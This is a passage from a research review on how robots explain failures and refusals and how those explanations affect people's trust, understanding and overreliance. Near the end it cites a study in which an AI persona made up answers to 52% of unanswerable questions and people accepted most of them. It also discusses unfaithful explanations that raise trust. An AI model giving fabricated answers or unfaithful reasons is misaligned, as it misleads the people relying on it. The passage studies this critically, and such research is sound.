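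Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied trust directly in *A tale of two explanations*. Their robot learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles. One part of the system predicted what the hand should feel, and another represented the order of the steps. Live pictures of the robot's internal decisions raised people's trust more than a written summary did. But the explanations that raised trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that helped most in opening the bottle. An engineer who chooses an explanation because it raises trust may therefore leave out much of what makes the robot succeed.

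### What people want to know after a failed handover

Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, analysed answers from an online study with 372 participants. Each participant watched a video of a robot failing to hand over a cup when asked. They didn't know that the cup was slightly out of reach. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at the cup and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In three of the six versions, it also shook its head.

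Participants wanted an explanation in every version, including those in which the robot reached for the cup. The movements that should have made the problem clear instead raised new questions. Participants took the headshake for disobedience and wanted to know why the robot had disobeyed. When the arm kept moving, they wanted to know what it was trying to do.

The researchers then sorted people's reasons for wanting an explanation. One answer could contain several reasons:

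| Reason for wanting an explanation | People | Share of 372 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot did not do what they expected | 98 | 26.3% |
| To confirm that the robot will do the task, do it correctly, or is able to | 82 | 22.0% |
| To understand the robot better | 53 | 14.3% |
| To fix the robot or get it fixed | 43 | 11.6% |
| To correct their own request or behaviour | 21 | 5.6% |

Relatively few participants mentioned fixing something, although a faithful reason matters most for this purpose. An operator who hears "The cup is out of my reach" knows to move the cup, but wouldn't learn this from a false reason. The participants could do nothing about the cup in the video, so people standing next to a real robot might mention practical help more often.

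### Explaining a failure so that someone can help

In a later experiment, people did have to help. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots*, had participants fill a shelf together with a Baxter, a robot with two arms. The participant put objects on a table, four in each of four rounds, and the robot tried to move them to the shelf. It failed with nine of the 16 objects, for one or two of three reasons:

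- **Pick:** the object didn't fit in the gripper, so the person had to place it there.
- **Carry:** the object was too heavy for the arm, so the person had to take it and put it on the shelf.
- **Place:** the arm couldn't reach the lower part of the shelf, so the person had to finish the job.

The robot explained its failures at four levels of detail. For a carry failure, they were:

| Level | What the robot does |
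|---|---|
| 0 | Lets its arm sink and shakes its head |
| 1 | Also reports that it failed to carry the object and asks the person to carry it |
| 2 | Also gives the cause, which is that the object is too heavy for its arm |
| 3 | Also mentions that it was able to pick the object up, and asks the person to put it on the shelf |

Some participants received the same level of explanation throughout. For others, the robot began with level 3 and gave less detail in later rounds, since people may not need the full explanation again when a failure repeats.

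*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) reports that the level of explanation significantly affected how often people solved carry failures (p = 0.0023) and how long they took (p = 0.0075). It didn't significantly affect how long they took with pick and place failures. These tests compare three levels at once, so a significant result doesn't by itself show that more detail is better.

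The wording of the requests may be one reason carry failures stood out. "Hand it to me" makes clear what to do after a pick failure, but "carry it for me" doesn't specify where the object should go. Only the level 3 request mentions the shelf. If wording is the reason, the instruction made the difference rather than the cause of the failure.

People's satisfaction with the explanation did not differ significantly between the levels (p = 0.29), so satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown the effect on what people did.

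Some people knew they should take the object back but did not know how. After a carry or place failure, the robot held out the object and asked the person to take it. The gripper opened only if the person pulled with a force of at least 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object, or after ten seconds. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2023) reports that some people pulled straight away, while others held the object without pulling and waited, and some of them told the robot to let go. Of 68 participants, 48 changed how they took objects during the session. For those who waited, an extra sentence, "pull and I will let go", might have helped more than a better account of the failure.

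The experiment can't show whether the robot's reasons have to be faithful, because the researchers programmed the failures in advance for each type of object. The explanation "too heavy for my arm" came from a script, not a measurement, though the script did give people a workable remedy.

The levels come from a 2021 study by Das, Banerjee and Chernova. According to Khanna and colleagues, people in that study were best at identifying the failure and its solution when the explanation included both the context of the failed action and the actions before it. This is evidence of understanding, since people had to work out what was wrong.

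### Empathic and constructive refusals

A robot that declines a dangerous request may gain trust by doing so. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, gave 54 people, most of them young adults in Ukraine, ten short texts in which someone asks a robot to do something risky. In one, a supervisor wants it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each text, chance decided which of three responses the participant read:

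| Response | Example | Mean trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe compliance | The robot lifts the crate | 2.84 |
| Empathic refusal | The robot is worried that someone could get hurt | 6.11 |
| Constructive refusal | The robot can't lift the crate safely but offers to fetch a dolly | 6.20 |

People rated the constructive refusals as safest and the empathic ones as most empathic. They trusted the two almost equally, so the large difference in trust was between refusing and obeying.

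Every refusal in these texts contained a reason or an alternative, so the ratings can't show how much an explanation adds to a refusal. All the requests were also clearly dangerous, and people may be less understanding when a robot won't pick up a mug because a cloth covers it. An empathic refusal that says "I'm worried" would be unfaithful even if people liked it, because comparing a confidence of 0.46 with a threshold of 0.5 involves no worry.

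Kuzmenko and Shvai also report that explaining refusals helps to sustain trust. This result comes from a simulation in which a formula updates the trust of an imaginary person after each step:

new trust = (1 − λ)·old trust + η₁·safe − η₂·harm + η₃·explained

The last three terms correspond to a safe outcome, harm, and an explained refusal, and each contains a 1 if its event happened and a 0 otherwise. The constants η₁, η₂ and η₃ set the size of each effect, and λ determines how quickly trust fades. The formula adds the η₃ term, so if η₃ is positive, every explained refusal raises trust. The researchers fitted these constants to the ratings above, which included no unexplained refusals for comparison. The simulation is useful for testing how a policy behaves under these assumptions, but it isn't independent evidence that explaining refusals would make real people trust the robot more.

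### Does a reason make a refusal more acceptable?

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly compared explained and unexplained refusals, though without a robot. They showed 599 people 18 factual questions, each with a response from a language model. Some responses were correct answers, some were made up, and for most groups two or four were refusals. The unexplained refusal was a single sentence. The explained one added that the model had not found enough information or had found conflicting information.

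The table shows people's mean satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Refusals among 18 answers | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal significantly improved satisfaction when refusals were rare. The improvement was smaller when refusals were frequent, and could be due to chance. Even the highest satisfaction with a refusal was near the bottom of the scale. People preferred made-up answers to refusals, although they rated the made-up answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

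The reasons were not faithful here either. The researchers had prepared all the responses beforehand and varied which reason appeared with which question, so no model had searched for information and found too little. As in the board game, the reasons affected people even though no decision had depended on them, and it made no difference which of the two reasons people read.

The model in the group with four refusals declined 22% of questions, and a robot could easily refuse as often. With all its checks in force, Kallakuri's system for copying human demonstrations would have refused the same share of its tests. If people react to robots as the participants reacted to the model, giving a reason for each refusal might do little to make them more satisfied. But a made-up answer did the participants no harm, whereas a robot that attempts a bad grasp may break the mug, so people who have to deal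 with the breakage may think better of refusals.

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusals make the remaining answers seem more accurate, since people might take refusals as a sign of caution. They found no such effect. Half of the remaining answers were made up in every group, so people would have been wrong to trust them more. A robot with a good confidence threshold does succeed more often in the attempts it makes, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice.

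### Gesture, sentence or picture

Explanations take time and can interrupt the work. Kerzel and colleagues therefore propose that a robot should begin with the least disruptive kind and move up only if necessary. They distinguish three levels:

1. **A gesture, a look or a facial expression.** It signals immediately that there is a problem, even in a noisy room, but can't convey complex reasoning.
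2. **A spoken sentence.** It can tell the person what the robot has detected, what it intends to do and what went wrong.
3. **A picture with speech.** It shows something about the processing inside a neural network, such as a saliency map, while the robot describes what the picture shows.

In one example, a person asks the robot NICO for a lemon. NICO confirms the request, then looks surprised, and the person realises something is wrong. NICO explains that it can't identify the lemon. The person is sure there is one on the table and asks what NICO recognises, so the robot shows its detections on a screen and talks through them. NICO moves to the next level of explanation when the previous one leaves a question open.

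If the robot declines to grasp the mug under the dishcloth, a surprised face would show the operator that it hasn't switched off. Saying "I can't see enough of the mug" would normally be a sufficient explanation. The picture becomes useful if the robot still declines after the cloth is gone. Kerzel and colleagues advise against showing pictures to non-experts without a description.

Some evidence supports the individual levels. In a test with 20 people, participants reliably recognised five of NICO's seven facial expressions, including surprise. In another study, people helped NICO practise grasping. Some followed instructions from an experimenter, while others followed instructions from NICO, which announced what it was trying to do and when it had failed. The second group touched the robot or the object more often on their own initiative. NICO's announcements may have contributed to this,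 but so may the absence of an experimenter giving instructions.

These studies don't compare the stepwise approach with starting at the second level. One reason to start there when a robot declines a request is that people who watched the cup videos saw the headshake as disobedience. Explaining before anyone asks may also help people understand the robot, since Cruz and colleagues cite a study in which earlier explanations led to better understanding. A robot could show the surprised face while speaking the sentence, and show the picture only if someone asks.

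### Liking an explanation and understanding the robot

Ratings of usefulness, satisfaction or human-likeness measure how people feel about an explanation. To measure understanding, researchers have to give people a task with a correct answer, such as predicting the robot's next action or finding the cause of a failure. The survey in which non-experts preferred percentages to Q-values collected only ratings. The experiment with explanations from decision trees also tested people's predictions, and people showed no clear preference for the explanations that helped them predict.

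Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, collected both kinds of data from 39 people. They learned the policies of two simulated robots that move across a grid, collecting rewards and paying costs. One robot delivers packages and should avoid mud unless the detour is too long. Participants watched examples of the robot's routes and then practised in one of three ways:

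- predicting the robot's route in a new grid
- predicting the route and explaining the prediction in writing
- finding the mistake in a wrong route, correcting it and explaining both

Everyone then predicted routes in further grids, and 30 people took another test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted correct routes and calculated regret, which is the reward lost by following the participant's route instead of the best one. If the best route earns 10 and the participant's route earns 7, the regret is 3. Measuring regret gives partial credit to someone who has understood most of the policy.

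The type of practice had no significant effect on correct routes or regret in either test. The groups that wrote explanations improved slightly by the second test while the other group got worse, and Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining helps people remember. But these differences weren't significant either, and with only 8 to 12 people per group they could easily be due to chance.

The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of how much each exercise had improved their understanding. In earlier trial runs, Narayan noticed that people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If this holds for robot explanations, an operator who wrongly thinks the bowl is the problem may rate an explanation that attributes the problem to the bowl higher than one that correctly attributes it to the cloth.

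The participants' own written explanations were more revealing. People who mostly wrote about drawbacks and trade-offs, such as crossing mud versus taking a longer route, generally predicted better than those who copied earlier examples or restated the goal. They may have been better at the task anyway, but asking operators to explain a robot's decision in their own words could show what they have misunderstood.

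### Relying on the robot too much

People rely too much on a robot if they let it carry on when they should step in. A convincing explanation could make this more likely. Suppose that an arm announces 100 grasps, of which 80 would succeed and 20 would fail, and that an operator can stop each one. The numbers are invented:

| Explanation | Grasps allowed | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 60 | 5 |
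| Always reassuring | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Points out real problems | 77 | 75 | 2 |

The reassuring explanation makes the operator allow the most grasps and would probably get the highest trust ratings. It also triples the number of failures compared with no explanation. With the explanation that points out real problems, the operator steps in more often and at the right moments.

Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, recommend measuring trust with both a questionnaire and behaviour, such as how often people rely on the robot or comply with it. In the invented example, both measures could favour the reassuring explanation, so researchers would also have to count good and bad grasps separately. Sanneman and Shah add that trust should match the robot's abilities both overall and for each function. For example, an operator might be right to trust an arm with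 sponges but not with wine glasses.

Cruz and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated human-robot team in which explanations improved both trust and team performance, so higher trust can be justified. But none of the robot experiments in this section tested whether a plausible but wrong reason leads people to allow a bad grasp. Ambsdorf and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-like traits can increase trust, so unfaithful reasons could cause overreliance in this way. Their own participants, however, did not bet more on the robot that seemed more human.

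Studies of language models offer closer evidence. In one that Nahar and colleagues cite, an AI persona made up answers to 52% of questions that had no answer, and people accepted them in more than half of these cases. In another, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model. NICO's "perhaps" might have the same effect on an operator. This would be appropriate for the detections in red boxes, most of which were wrong, but using the word for reliable detections would make people step in unnecessarily.
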